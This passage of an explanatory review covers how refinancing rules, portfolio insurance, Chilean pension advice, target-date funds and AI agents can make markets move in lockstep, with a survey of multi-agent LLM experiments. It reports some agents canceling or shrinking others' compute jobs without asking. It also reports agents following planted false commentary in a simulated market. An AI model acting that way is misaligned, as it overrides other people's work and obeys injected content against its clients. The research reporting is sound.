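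The study then considers a mortgage that refinances itself. Its rate drops whenever the market rate reaches a new low and never rises, and the borrower pays nothing for the change. This is the closest the model comes to giving everyone a perfect agent. To break even, investors raise the average starting rate by 103 basis points, from 4.81 to 5.84 percent, which adds about $190 to the initial monthly payment on a $300,000 loan. Under a different assumption about what investors expect, the increase is 110 basis points.

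These borrowers are easy to predict, but they start with higher mortgage rates. In the model, leaving out the cost of making loans, the average starting rate is 4.14 percent with today's mix of fast and slow borrowers. It rises to 4.63 percent if all borrowers are as attentive as the average person taking out a new loan, and to 5.42 percent if refinancing is automatic. Nearly 40 percent of the increase therefore comes from making borrowers alike. The earlier burnout example shows why. The average loan lasts 55 months when half the borrowers refinance at 10 percent a month and half at 1 percent, but only 18 months when they all refinance at 5.5 percent. The model doesn't capture the benefit of predictability, though, because it assumes investors don't mind risk.

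Investors seem to have made only a small part of this adjustment so far. Morgan Stanley expects the extra yield on MBS to widen by only about 10 basis points in its base case. In Berger and colleagues' model, mortgage rates would rise by about 35 basis points if attention increased as much as it did after the Irish letters, and Morgan Stanley's scenario involves a much larger change in behavior. The two figures measure different things, but the gap fits Connelly's view that the risk is underpriced. Strategists at FHN Financial gave a similar warning in July, according to Mortgage Professional.

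Higher rates would not stop the hedging loop, because they compensate investors for the prepayment option without removing it. Investors also cannot change the terms of existing mortgages. The price of an MBS backed by these loans can fall, but the homeowners keep the same right to refinance.

Changes to the terms of new loans could do more. Borrowers now finance about 80 percent of the cost of taking out a new mortgage through a higher rate, so refinancing looks cheap. Zhang (2023) estimates that cross-subsidies cause about 28 percent of all refinancing, because active borrowers don't bear its full cost. If agents accepted every such offer, lenders would probably have to charge more of the cost upfront. Agents would then wait for larger drops in rates, which would undo part of the change. Lenders could raise upfront charges without a new law, but they would probably need to lose money on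 fast borrowers first.

### Who gains and who loses

In Berger and colleagues' model, automatic refinancing helps the slowest borrowers most, lowering their average rate over time by 70 basis points. The reduction would be 120 basis points if starting rates did not rise. The two fastest groups pay more than they do now because slow borrowers no longer subsidize them. This makes the market fairer on the whole, since slow borrowers tend to have lower incomes.

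Some would-be home buyers also lose. Lenders decide how much someone can borrow based on the first payment, not on what the payment may become later. Berger and colleagues estimate that the higher starting rate would push about 18 percent of borrowers over a common limit on debt relative to income. Those borrowers would have to buy a cheaper home or find a larger down payment. The estimate holds house prices constant, and the problem would be worse if lower lifetime costs led other buyers to bid prices up.

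Real agents would probably save borrowers less than the automatic mortgage does, because an agent has to apply for a new loan each time and someone has to pay for that process. Lenders would make more loans but might earn less on each one, since agents would compare so many offers. Investors who bought MBS expecting borrowers to refinance slowly would lose money to homeowners who refinanced sooner.

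The years before everyone has an agent may be hardest on people without one. Early users benefit from prompt refinancing while starting rates are still low. As more people get agents, starting rates rise for everyone, including those who never refinance. Abel (2025), in *Equilibrium Mortgage Design with Heterogeneous Borrowers*, estimates that unsophisticated borrowers already overpay by about 15 percent relative to sophisticated ones, partly for a refinancing option they don't use. Each household is better off getting an agent whatever the others do, but each new user slightly raises the price for households still without one.

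None of these estimates includes the hedging loop, because Berger and colleagues take short-term interest rates as given and the investors in their model don't need to hedge. If agents did make interest rates more volatile, the prepayment option would be worth more, and investors would charge new borrowers more for it.

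## Other delegated rules that shook or steadied markets

Mortgage hedging is one of several cases in which many people left a decision to an agent or adviser and ended up trading alike. In 1987, American pension funds sold stocks by formula as the market fell. In the 2010s, hundreds of thousands of Chileans moved their pensions when one firm emailed them. Millions of Americans now own retirement funds that automatically buy stocks after prices fall. Only some of these rules made markets less stable.

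### Portfolio insurance and the 1987 crash

Portfolio insurance is a formula that a fund follows to limit its losses, selling stocks as their prices fall. In a simple version, the fund sets a floor for its total value and holds stocks worth three times its cushion, which is the amount its value exceeds the floor. A $100 million fund with a floor of $80 million has a cushion of $20 million, so it holds $60 million of stocks and keeps the rest in safe assets. If stocks fall 10 percent, the fund is worth $94 million and the cushion shrinks to $14 million. The formula now allows only $42 million of stocks. The fund has $54 million, so it sells $12 million.

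This protects a single fund well, as long as someone will buy its stocks at close to the last price. By October 1987, advisers were applying such formulas to $60–90 billion of stocks. The formulas all responded to the same signal, a fall in the stock market, and the resulting sales could push the market down further.

Stocks fell by about 10 percent between Wednesday, October 14 and Friday, October 16. A presidential task force led by Nicholas Brady later estimated that the formulas required at least $12 billion of sales over those days, but that the funds had sold less than $4 billion. Other traders knew that more sales were coming and tried to sell first. On Monday, the Dow Jones Industrial Average fell 22.6 percent. Portfolio insurers sold about $6 billion of stocks and stock futures that day, out of roughly $40 billion traded.

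Economists still disagree about how much of the crash the formulas caused, because trading records show who sold but not how prices would have moved without the formulas. The economist Richard Roll compared 23 national stock markets and found that 19 of them fell by more than 20 percent that month, although portfolio insurance was used mainly in the United States. The formulas probably did not start the crash, but they may well have made the American market fall faster.

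### One adviser and many loyal clients in Chile

The evidence from Chile is much better, because one firm sent dated instructions to a large group of savers. Chilean workers must put 10 percent of their pay into personal pension accounts. They choose among five types of fund, from A, which holds the most stocks, to E, which holds mostly Chilean bonds, and can switch for free. In 2011, a firm called Felices y Forrados ("Happy and Loaded") began emailing subscribers, who paid about $20 a year, when it thought they should switch.

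The firm's clients simply followed its emailed recommendations, though it never disclosed how it chose them. Da, Larrain and colleagues, in *Coordinated Noise Trading* (2016), found that the firm was more likely to recommend stocks after they had risen for a week, but recent prices explained only a small part of its choices.

Few people followed the first recommendations. After the firm became popular in 2012, a single email could move between $1 billion and $5 billion within days, or 10 to 20 percent of the assets of the funds involved. A switch of $2.5 billion meant trading about $395 million of Chilean stocks, almost twice the market's normal daily turnover. Aldunate, Da and colleagues (2023) report in *Pension Fund Flows, Exchange Rates, and Covered Interest Rate Parity* that by early 2020 the firm had made 82 recommendations and had 130,000 paying subscribers, with many more followers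 on social media. They found that about 384,000 people, roughly 4 percent of the pension system's members, made switches that matched the firm's advice between 2014 and 2020. Their average balance was about $22,500, so together they had perhaps $9 billion of the system's $175 billion. This minority could move the market because its members all switched in the same direction in the same week.

Chilean stocks moved about 1 percent in the recommended direction on the first trading day after an email, relative to world markets. They stayed there for about eight days and had returned to their earlier level after 15. The estimate depends somewhat on the method. Da and colleagues got 0.63 percent without the comparison to world markets, and 0.77 percent after allowing for recent returns and economic conditions. Cuevas, Bernhardt and Sanclemente (2020) estimated half a percent in *Following the Pied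 Piper of Pensioners*.

The recommendations also affected the currency, because fund A kept about three-quarters of its assets abroad. A switch between bonds and stocks required pension funds to trade almost $850 million in pesos, which moved the exchange rate by 0.59 percent over a few days. When the pension funds needed dollars, Chilean banks borrowed them abroad, sold them to the funds, and hedged by agreeing to buy dollars later, which also moved the price of dollars for future delivery. As in the mortgage market, the effects of savers' decisions spread to another market through firms that were only managing their own risk.

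#### Did the emails cause the price moves?

The firm may have been reacting to news that would have moved stock prices anyway. To test this, Da and colleagues used a statistical model of the firm's behavior to find 17 dates between 2003 and 2006, before the firm existed, when it would probably have told people to switch. Stock prices did not move unusually after those dates. The effect of the real emails was also more than twice as large once the firm had become popular, and stocks that made up a large part of fund A moved more than others.

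However, prices had already moved 0.64 percent in the same direction on the day before an email. Some traders may have guessed what was coming, since the firm sometimes posted a warning that it was reviewing its advice, or the firm may have been following the market. Da and colleagues left this earlier move out of their estimate, and the reversal within 15 days is further evidence that the later move was not a response to real news.

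Researchers disagree about how the emails moved prices. Da and colleagues found heavier trading in the ten largest stocks for 11 days. Cuevas and Bernhardt (2023), in *When financial advice rocks the market*, found that prices changed without unusually heavy trading. If they are right, other investors adjusted their prices as soon as they heard the advice. The emails are the cause in both explanations, but in the second, investors who expect others to trade in lockstep can move a market before most of those trades take place.

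#### What the clients got

The advice cost the clients money. The firm sent its emails after the market closed, and the pension funds priced each switch at the closing prices two days after the request. Stocks had already moved by then, so clients who switched into stocks paid the higher price and often held them while the price fell back.

Cuevas and colleagues estimate that followers earned 1.4 to 1.9 percentage points a year less than they would have by staying in one fund. They also calculate that clients who started with any of nine of the first 14 recommendations would have beaten every fund if they had received the prices from just before the market reacted. Doing the opposite of what the firm advised would have beaten every fund from almost any starting point, even with the actual delay. So the advice seems to have done badly largely because so many people took it. The size of the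 loss is less certain, since Aldunate and colleagues found that the yearly differences in returns were mostly too small to rule out chance.

In a survey by Cuevas and colleagues, 64 percent of the clients solved a compound-interest problem, compared with 3 to 5 percent of other savers. Many also knew that the advice had done badly. Yet 77 percent renewed their subscriptions, and poor results had almost no effect on renewals. People may be just as slow to leave an AI agent that they find useful for other things.

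The pension funds began to hold more cash to meet sudden requests, which probably lowers returns for other savers too over a working life. Chilean rules already limited switches to 5 percent of a fund's assets a day and queued later requests. If members asked to move 20 percent of a fund, the last of them waited up to four extra days. The limit spread out the trades, but it also gave each client a reason to hurry. Da and colleagues conclude in the published version of their study, *Destabilizing Financial Advice* (2018), that this made the flows larger.

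Switching kept growing, and in 2019 members moved 28.5 percent of all pension assets, according to Mosher and Antolin's *Effects of fund switches for Chilean pension members and their macroeconomic/financial impact* (2020). The firm closed in 2021 because it couldn't meet new capital requirements, which the regulator had introduced largely to drive such advisers out.

Chile is the closest precedent for one AI provider with many loyal clients. Unlike refinancing, which still saves a borrower money when a million others do it, the advice in Chile lost much of its value because so many savers followed it. AI agents could act faster than the Chilean savers, who had to read each email and submit a request themselves. Many took several days, which spread out the flow of requests.

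### Retirement funds that trade against the market

A target-date fund holds a mix of stocks and bonds that depends on when its owner expects to retire. Most hold 80 to 90 percent stocks until about 25 years before that date, then gradually reduce the share without the owner doing anything. A 2006 law made it easier for American employers to use these funds as the default choice in retirement plans. Together with balanced funds, which keep a fixed mix, they grew from less than $8 billion in 2000 to almost $6 trillion in 2021, according to *Retail Financial Innovation and Stock Market Dynamics* (Parker, Schoar and Sun, 2020).

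To keep its mix steady, such a fund has to sell stocks after they do better than bonds and buy them after they do worse. If S is the target share of stocks, the fund must trade this fraction of its assets:

Trade = S × (1 − S) × (return on stocks − return on bonds)

The amount is greatest when S is one half, and zero when a fund holds only stocks or only bonds. The table compares a $100 million fund that keeps 60 percent in stocks with the insured fund from the 1987 example, which also starts with $60 million in stocks. The table assumes that bond prices don't change.

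| Change in stock prices | Insured fund | Fund with a fixed 60 percent share |
|---|---|---|
| Down 10 percent | Sells $12 million | Buys $2.4 million |
| Up 10 percent | Buys $12 million | Sells $2.4 million |

The two funds hold the same assets and respond to the same signal, but they trade in opposite directions. The insured fund also trades five times as much, so absorbing its sales would take $500 million in fixed-share funds.

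Parker and colleagues checked whether real target-date funds behave this way, using their holdings from 2008 to 2018. The funds made about 45 percent of the predicted trades in the same month prices changed, and another 25 percent the next month. Many other mutual fund investors chase trends, putting money into stocks after prices rise. Target-date funds offset about 20 percent of those flows.

Target-date funds also affected the prices of individual stocks. When the stock market beat bonds by 1 percentage point in a month, stocks in which the funds owned a larger share (by one standard deviation) earned 2.8 basis points less than similar stocks. Some other difference between the stocks might explain this, but Parker and colleagues found no such pattern between 1987 and 2005, before the funds became large. They also compared S&P 500 stocks, which target-date funds own more of, with similar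 stocks outside the index. The results pointed the same way but were statistically weak under a stricter test.

Parker and Sun (2023), in *Target date funds as asset market stabilizers*, found that during the pandemic years of 2019 to 2022, the monthly returns of stocks with the most target-date ownership had a standard deviation of 11 percent, compared with 14 percent for those with the least. The link between higher ownership and lower volatility remained after they allowed for other differences between the stocks.

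All of this evidence concerns particular funds and stocks. Parker and colleagues calculate that the effect on the market as a whole is still too small to detect.

### Why the direction of a rule matters

The loop gain from the mortgage market, κ, applies here too. For agents that sell after a fall and buy after a rise, κ is positive and the total move is larger than the first one. For agents that do the opposite, κ is negative. If κ is −0.2, a first fall of 50 points leads to a recovery of 10, then a further fall of 2, and so on:

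Total move = 50 / (1 + 0.2) = 41.7

When more agents follow the same rule of trading against price moves, κ becomes more negative and the total price move gets smaller. These agents therefore steady a market even if they are identical, unless their trades are so large that the price overshoots in the other direction.

The size of the trades matters as well as their direction. In 1987, portfolio insurance formulas required $12 billion of sales after a 10 percent fall, or about 0.4 percent of an American stock market worth roughly $3 trillion. In Chile, purchases of about 0.48 percent of the available shares moved prices by 1.06 percent. At that ratio, the American sales would have lowered prices by another 0.9 percent, a loop gain of only 0.09. The gain was probably much higher on October 19, when many buyers had withdrawn, but the calculation suggests that portfolio insurance could do great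 damage only in a market already short of buyers.

In the Chilean case, clients moved in lockstep, but with very little feedback. They reacted to the firm's emails, which depended only weakly on prices. Each email caused a single jump that faded within weeks. When traders react to the price itself, each round of trading sets off the next. The hedgers in the mortgage market react to price moves in this way, as do the volatility and loss triggers in Kohli's simulated market.

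Funds that sell stocks as they rise can make prices steadier but less accurate. If stocks are rising because companies have become more profitable, the selling slows a rise that ought to happen. Harvey, Mazzoleni and Melone (2026), in *The Unintended Consequences of Rebalancing*, studied rebalancing by pension funds, target-date funds and other investors with about $20 trillion in stocks and bonds. They simulated a portfolio with 60 percent in stocks and compared its need to trade with daily returns from 1997 to 2023. When stocks had grown beyond their target share, their return the next day was 17 basis points lower. The effect was almost gone within two weeks, so it was probably not a lasting correction.

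Harvey and colleagues estimate that this costs the investors about 0.08 percent of their assets a year, or $16 billion. If the funds traded just as often but at unpredictable times, the cost would fall to 0.006 percent. Other traders can profit by acting first, and some pension funds admitted to anticipating these trades themselves. One said it was easier to have its own traders deal with the problem than to persuade its investment committee to change the rule.

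In *Discussion of “The Unintended Consequences of Rebalancing”* (2026), Parker finds the evidence credible but somewhat indirect, and thinks the cost is small compared with the cost of using such a simple rule at all. The earlier work on target-date funds may have missed the market-wide effect because it used monthly data. Parker also points out a risk in rules under which a fund trades only after drifting a set distance from its target. Funds usually reach that point on different days, but a very large one-day move can push many of them past it together, and they would then all trade against the move at once.

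### Agents that move bank deposits

AI agents could also move their clients' bank deposits. In an essay for the newsletter *Fintech Takes*, Todd Phillips of Georgia State University warns that this could cause bank runs. The scenario is hypothetical, and the largest American banks still bar outside agents from moving money. Phillips doubts that banks will bar them for long, because customers may prefer a bank that allows them.

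Suppose a client tells an agent to earn as much interest as possible, and one bank pays 0.5 percent while another pays 4 percent. A household with $20,000 at the first bank would gain $700 a year by moving it to the second. Many people leave such money where it is, much as they ignore chances to refinance. An agent would have little reason to wait, because moving a deposit costs almost nothing and the client can move it again the next day, whereas refinancing costs thousands of dollars and uses up a valuable option. The square-root rule for refinancing gives a threshold of zero when the cost is zero.

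Deposits also lack one of the mortgage market's main protections. Homeowners have loans at many different rates, so their agents would refinance at different times. Depositors at the same bank tend to get similar rates, so their agents would all see about the same gap.

The bank can keep its customers by paying 4 percent too, which costs it an extra $3.50 a year for every $100 of deposits. That would reduce its profits but not necessarily cause a run, because customers who are slow to move lose only some interest. A run becomes a danger when withdrawals force the bank to sell assets at a loss.

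For example, a bank has $100 of deposits and $10 of its owners' money. It holds $10 in cash and $100 in long-term bonds, which would sell for only $80 today because interest rates have risen.

| Deposits withdrawn | Bonds sold, at face value | Loss on the sale | Owners' money left |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | $0 | $0 | $10 |
| $30 | $25 | $5 | $5 |
| $50 | $50 | $10 | $0 |
| $60 | $62.50 | $12.50 | −$2.50 |

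If fewer than half of the deposits leave, the bank can hold its remaining bonds until they pay out in full, and everyone who stays gets their money back. If more than half leave, the bank can't repay everyone who stays. Higher interest rates make this more likely because they lower the value of the bonds and give agents better offers elsewhere.

A client might instead tell an agent to avoid losses. In March 2023, uninsured depositors at Silicon Valley Bank tried to withdraw $100 billion in two days, after the bank announced that it had sold bonds at a loss and needed new capital. Venture capital investors had urged the companies they funded to withdraw their money. Phillips imagines agents that read a similar announcement, with each deciding to move its own client's money. Such a run would not need a close network of investors to spread the warning.

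Phillips expects agents to run on only three or four language models, so at least a quarter of them would react identically, and thinks a bank would become insolvent if it lost a quarter of its deposits. This seems too strong, because agents on the same model would have different instructions and clients, and the bank in the example survives losing 30 percent. But any competent agent, whatever its model, would move an uninsured deposit out of a bank it expected to fail.

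Deposit insurance limits the danger. The federal government covers up to $250,000 per depositor at each bank, so most households have little reason to flee a weak one, though companies with larger balances do. But insurance doesn't stop agents from moving money to get higher rates, and these withdrawals could weaken a bank enough to frighten its uninsured depositors.

A homeowner loses little if the neighbors refinance first, but in a run the slowest depositors bear the losses. The harm could also arrive faster than in a wave of refinancing, because agents could move the money in minutes. Even the expectation of a limit on withdrawals can make a run worse. Phillips warns that such limits might lead other depositors to run, much as Chile's daily cap gave savers a reason to switch early.

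## How alike AI agents are, and what groups of them do in experiments

Phillips's warning about bank runs assumes that agents built on the same language model will react identically. Researchers have begun to test such assumptions by comparing the decisions of different models and by having groups of agents take part in simulated markets, share budgets and play simple games.

### How closely models' decisions match

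Ross and colleagues described 64 market situations to seven language models and asked each how much it would buy or sell. The situations varied in the gap between the asset's price and its estimated true value, the recent trend, volatility and analysts' opinions. Any competent trader buys when the price is too low, so they removed the part of each model's trades that followed the price gap. They then measured how closely the remaining parts matched within each of the 21 pairs of models.

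More capable models matched more closely. A pair's average capability and whether both models came from the same company together explained about half of the variation in these correlations, though sharing a company made no statistically significant difference.

Mixing models would therefore cancel out only part of the shared behavior. The remaining trades of a single model had a variance of 0.021. By the formula for correlated agents, averaging an unlimited number of such models would reduce the variance only to 0.010. That implies a correlation of about 0.48, which makes the group equivalent to roughly two independent decision-makers. Kohli's estimate for consumer investment agents was also about two.

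These results are less certain than the statistical tests suggest. The 21 pairs come from only seven models, most of them small or mid-sized, and one unusual model affects six of the pairs. The researchers also averaged five answers from each model before comparing them, which removes some of the randomness that would separate two real agents. Some of the measured similarity may also come from good models responding sensibly to the same analysts' opinions, because the part of a trade that doesn't follow the price gap is not all error.

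Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, tested whether small open models miss the same quiz questions. They gave the models a right and a wrong answer to each question. The table shows some of their error correlations, converted into the effective number of independent forecasters in a group of ten.

| Ten forecasters | Correlation of errors | Effective number |
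|---|---|---|
| Copies of one model (average of four families) | 0.68 | 1.4 |
| Models from different families | 0.40 | 2.2 |
| Copies of Tulu 3 70B before preference training | 0.47 | 1.9 |
| Copies of Tulu 3 70B after preference training | 0.75 | 1.3 |

In preference training, developers teach a model to give the kind of answer that people rate highly. This training pushes a model toward a single answer to each question, so its copies agree more often. It also raised the accuracy of the Tulu model from 68 to 78 percent, so developers have a good reason to keep using it. Simulated prediction markets with 5 to 40 copies of a Llama model were right 66 to 70 percent of the time, no better than a single copy, which was right 70 percent of the time.

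Some of this correlation would appear in any group, because some questions are hard for everyone. The quiz also focuses on common misconceptions, which models may have learned from the same texts. Without a human group for comparison, it is hard to say how much of the similarity is specific to AI.

The two studies seem to disagree about whether a shared origin matters, but Ross and colleagues compared different models from the same company, while Begin and colleagues compared copies of the same model. Clients of one popular assistant would mostly be using copies of the same model. Copies given the same input have the same probability of each response, as *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) points out, but they can still respond differently.

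### What similar traders did to a simulated market

In the simulated market described earlier, language models kept the price close to the asset's true value until Ross and colleagues gave them all the same false commentary. Each market contained copies of one model plus traders who bought and sold at random. When the information was good, the models that traded the most per dollar of mispricing did best. Without random traders, a Gemini model kept the price within 1.33 of the true value on average, compared with 2.10 for the more cautious Claude Sonnet 4.6.

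When the commentary was neutral, every order pushed the price toward the true value. False commentary lowered the proportion of orders that did so to 68 percent for the Gemini model, 54 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5, and 42 percent for Sonnet. Errors rose with each increase in the models' share of the market.

The researchers ran each condition with false commentary only three times, but errors five to seven times the level with random traders alone are unlikely to be due to chance. However, the test was extreme, because eight comments appeared every round and all of them told the agents to trade on the lower estimate. The result therefore partly measures how readily models follow instructions.

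The market was also very simple. It had one asset, so traders who disliked it could not switch to another, unlike the agents in Kohli's simulation. The price responded to the average order per trader, so the experiment cannot show how many agents it would take to move a real market. The asset's true value never depended on its price, whereas a real company can get into trouble because its shares have fallen.

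Similar agents can do harm even without false information. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, simulated a crash the size of the "flash crash" of 2010, when American stocks plunged and recovered within minutes. Prices fell by 9.2 percent without AI agents and by 17.3 percent with 400 agents built on a model that sells when prices fall. In the terms used for mortgage hedging, that is a loop gain of about 0.47, twice the highest estimate for 2003. The figure depends on how large the 400 agents are relative to the simulated market, so it is more useful as an illustration of the mechanism than as a forecast. As with portfolio insurance, the damage came from a rule of selling when prices fall.

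### When agents disagree

Identical agents do not always act alike. Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, in *Ex Machina*, a working paper from the European Central Bank, put AI investors in a situation much like a bank run. A fund has 50 investors, and 30 of them can either withdraw $1 now or stay. To pay out $1 early, the fund has to sell $1.25 of its assets, and the investors who stay bear the cost. If W others withdraw, an investor who stays gets:

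Payment for staying = 2θ × (50 − 1.25W) / (50 − W)

Here θ is the quality of the fund's investments, which the researchers varied from 0.4 to 1. At a quality of 0.6, staying pays $1.20 if nobody else withdraws and about $0.79 if the other 29 all do. Staying is better as long as fewer than 20 of them withdraw. Whatever the others do, everyone should withdraw if the quality is below 0.5 and stay if it is above about 0.77. In between, the right choice depends on what the others do.

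The researchers tested two kinds of AI investor, one of which was Q-learning programs, which use a common type of reinforcement learning. When the payment for staying was certain, these programs behaved sensibly, and all switched from withdrawing to staying at a quality of about 0.56. When the researchers let the fund default, without changing its average return, the programs kept withdrawing together up to a quality of about 0.85, even though staying would have paid more on average whatever the others did.

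Anand and colleagues call this the hot stove effect, after a cat that burns itself once and then avoids even cold stoves. Suppose the quality is 0.8 and nobody else withdraws. Staying then pays $2 in 80 percent of rounds and nothing in the rest, an average of $1.60. After each round, the program moves its estimate a tenth of the way toward the latest payoff. Five defaults in a row take the estimate from $1.60 to $0.94, less than the certain $1 from withdrawing. The chance of five in a row is about 1 in 3,000, but training lasts 500,000 rounds. Once the estimate is below $1, the program rarely stays, so it rarely gets the good results that would correct the estimate.

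The other investors were 30 separate copies of the language model DeepSeek R1, all with the same instructions. The possibility of default made almost no difference to their decisions. They all withdrew when quality was low and all stayed when it was high, but they split in the middle range. In their written reasoning, they correctly worked out how many withdrawals would make staying a mistake, but they made different assumptions about the others. Some assumed that everyone would settle on the better outcome, some treated the others as equally likely to stay or leave, and some planned for the worst case.

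The disagreement disappeared when each copy received a slightly different private estimate of the fund's quality instead of the exact figure. In the round that the researchers examined closely, all 30 copies adopted the same rule of withdrawing if the estimate was below a cutoff. Sixteen withdrew and 14 stayed, only because their estimates differed. The experiment gives some support to Danielsson and Uthemann's model of runs, which assumes that investors behave this way, but it tested only one language model and ran each condition three times.

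### Why both studies can be right

The traders in the experiment by Ross and colleagues received an estimate of the asset's true value, so they could decide whether to buy or sell without guessing what the other traders would do. The investors in the fund game also agreed when the right choice didn't depend on what others did, but they disagreed when it did and they had no basis for a guess.

Agents can split in some situations and still be very similar overall. Suppose every agent withdraws in a third of situations, every agent stays in another third, and each agent chooses at random in the rest. The correlation between any two agents across all situations is then 0.67, and 30 agents are equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones. The splits in that last third make the outcome of a run harder to predict, but they do little to vary the agents' behavior when conditions clearly favor one choice.

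The type of AI also affects how AI investors behave in a run. The Q-learning programs made the same costly mistake together because they had all learned from the same kind of bad luck. The language models avoided it because they calculated the average return from the description they were given. Testing only one type would give a misleading picture.

### Less herding and less variety

Herding often means ignoring your own information and copying other people. In a typical laboratory test, each trader gets a private hint about an asset's value and can also see what earlier traders did. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Hansen and Lee (2025) gave language models such a test and found that the models relied more on their own hints and copied others less than people do.

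Markets of language models can also be more stable than markets of people. *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) tested models in a laboratory market where people usually create a bubble and then a crash. The models mostly kept prices near the asset's true value, but their final wealth also varied less than people's does. In *Can Generative AI agents behave like humans?*, del Rio-Chanona, Pangallo and Hommes (2025) likewise found that language models reproduced the broad patterns of human markets with less variety among traders.

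This calm is not guaranteed. Wang and Saxena mention another simulation, in which language-model traders on a social network did form bubbles.

Less herding means that agents copy each other less, but it does little to prevent them from acting in lockstep. A trader who ignores the crowd and follows a private hint makes the market more stable only if other traders have different hints.

### Thousands of agents trading real money

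*What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) describes how 3,505 AI agents traded users' real cryptocurrency over three weeks. All the agents ran on the same Qwen model. About every five minutes, each one could buy or sell among 12 memecoins, which are tokens with no business behind them, or wait. Users set limits on things like risk and trade size, and could add written instructions.

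On March 1, 45 percent of the active agents (1,544 of 3,454) bought the same token within an hour. The average overlap between two agents' portfolios (the tokens both held, as a share of the tokens either held) rose from 30 to 47 percent.

Barton and colleagues also counted 3,878 sell cascades, in which at least ten agents sold within ten minutes. But the agents took about 300,000 actions over the three weeks, or about 100 every ten minutes, so ten sales in that time would often happen by chance. And 93 percent of trades took place in five-minute periods that included both buying and selling. Copies of one model with different clients and instructions often took opposite sides, although at times nearly half of them made the same purchase.

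A second group of agents from the same laboratory, trading mostly with simulated money, became more alike because their screens steered them toward the same few assets. The screens listed only the three assets that had risen the most, the three that had fallen the most and the three most heavily traded. Agents chose the third-biggest riser 1.75 times as often as the fourth, which was not among the listed risers, even though the two were otherwise similar.

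Users' settings affected how much the agents borrowed more than users' written instructions did. The typical position was five times the money put up, whether the market was calm or volatile. The researchers replayed 416 of these situations with several leading models and could not detect a difference in the quality of their decisions. Changing the model may therefore do less to make agents behave differently than changing the menus and default settings around them.

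### Sharing a limited resource

In the El Farol problem, agents do badly if too many of them make the same choice. In *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, Johnson (2026) had seven agents repeatedly decide whether to use a shared resource with room for one to six of them. The agents used very small language models, such as GPT-2, to predict demand from its recent history. An agent earned a point each time it used the resource when there was room or stayed away when there was not.

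Johnson compared several versions of the group. In the simplest, the agents had no language model, and each flipped a weighted coin to decide whether to use the resource. If there was room for two of the seven, each agent tried two-sevenths of the time. In the most sophisticated version, the agents used different models, learned from past results and clustered with others that had similar habits.

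With room for only one agent, the sophisticated group overloaded the resource in about 92 percent of rounds, while the coin-flippers would do so in 26 percent. With room for five or six, the sophisticated group almost never overloaded it, but the coin-flippers would in about a third of rounds. The sophisticated group began to do better than the coin-flippers when there was room for about half the agents. When room was scarce, identical agents that learned from experience did worst of all, because all seven could end up making the same choice.

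The study's design offers a simpler explanation for the overload than intelligence, the cause its title suggests. Johnson gave each agent a number from 0 to 1 that set how far it followed its model's forecast or did the opposite. The numbers were evenly spread, so if all the forecasts were the same, an average of 3.5 agents would try to use the resource regardless of its capacity. That is too many for a small resource and few enough for a large one. The coin-flippers did better under scarcity because Johnson had set their coins' odds to match the size of the resource, while the other agents never learned its size.

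In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, Mori and Johnson (2026) ran a similar game with commercial models and told the agents the resource's capacity. Groups of three or four larger models, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5, overloaded the resource in 72.5 percent of rounds, compared with 53.8 percent for smaller models and 26 to 31 percent for players that chose by coin flip. The runs with larger and smaller models also differed in other settings, so size may not explain the whole gap between them.

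The coin-flippers are a demanding standard here too, because the researchers told the models to maximize their own points. Suppose three agents share a resource with room for one. If each agent chooses at random in the way that best serves itself, it will try to use the resource half the time, and the group will overload the resource in half of all rounds. The smaller models therefore did about as well as self-interested players should, and only the larger ones did clearly worse.

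Scarcity does not always make agents perform worse. In *The Energy Society* (2026), agents spent energy to do jobs that earned them more energy. When the researchers halved the number of jobs, the larger models stayed active for fewer rounds on average, but the three small models remained active and efficient.

### One agent for everyone, or one each

The agents in these games had no clients. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, gave them clients with competing needs, in 77 scenarios across four settings:

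- Researchers share an overnight budget for running AI jobs.
- Programmers share the computers that test their code before a release.
- Patients need urgent appointments at a fully booked clinic.
- Groups of people share a food order, a restaurant booking or a trip.

In some runs, a single agent served everyone. In others, each person had their own agent, and the agents could message each other. The table shows results for two models. For the first two settings, the figures are percentages of the best possible result. For the clinic, they show how often the urgent patient got an appointment in time and the patient who lost that slot got a new one.

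| | Claude Opus 5: one agent | Claude Opus 5: separate agents | Claude Sonnet 5: one agent | Claude Sonnet 5: separate agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared budget | 64 | 30 | 32 | 12 |
| Code release | 92 | 81 | 93 | 78 |
| Clinic | 84 | 71 | 74 | 65 |

In the fourth setting, one person asked for something specific, such as only a side dish. The single agent honored the request about twice as often as the separate agents did.

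Inactivity, interference and poor timing were bigger problems than lockstep. In the shared-budget setting, many agents never did anything. With GPT-5.6-sol, 82 percent of agents ever acted in groups of four, but only 25 percent did in groups of sixteen. Other agents interfered too much, and some GPT and Qwen agents canceled or shrank others' jobs without asking. For shared orders, the problem was often timing. Someone had nearly always sent the request to the agent that placed the order, but that agent had the message in view only 47 to 67 percent of the time when it ordered.

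Part of a single agent's advantage comes from seeing every request at once, which separate agents can match only by exchanging messages. When each patient gave the clinic all the important facts in one call, separate agents came within four percentage points of the single agent for three of the five models tested.

Better procedures also helped. In the clinic, Paliskara and colleagues told the separate agents to insist on a same-day visit for urgent patients, act on information from relatives, and finish each booking before ending the call. This raised Opus 5's success rate from 71 to 95 percent, compared with 84 percent for the single agent without those instructions. In the fourth setting, the researchers reran orders and bookings that had gone wrong, and stopped agents from completing them while they had unread messages. Opus 5 got 73 percent of the reruns right with this rule and 46 percent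 without it.

### Copying an arbitrary choice

*AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, 2024) reports an experiment in which large groups of agents settled on the same meaningless option. *Science Advances* published the paper in 2026, and Öz (2026) covered the experiment that August for the news site ScienceAlert in *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To*.

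Each agent started with one of two arbitrary opinions. The researchers then repeatedly picked an agent at random, showed it everyone else's current opinion and asked it to choose again. For nearly all the models, the probability of choosing the first option was close to:

P = ½ [1 + tanh(βm)]

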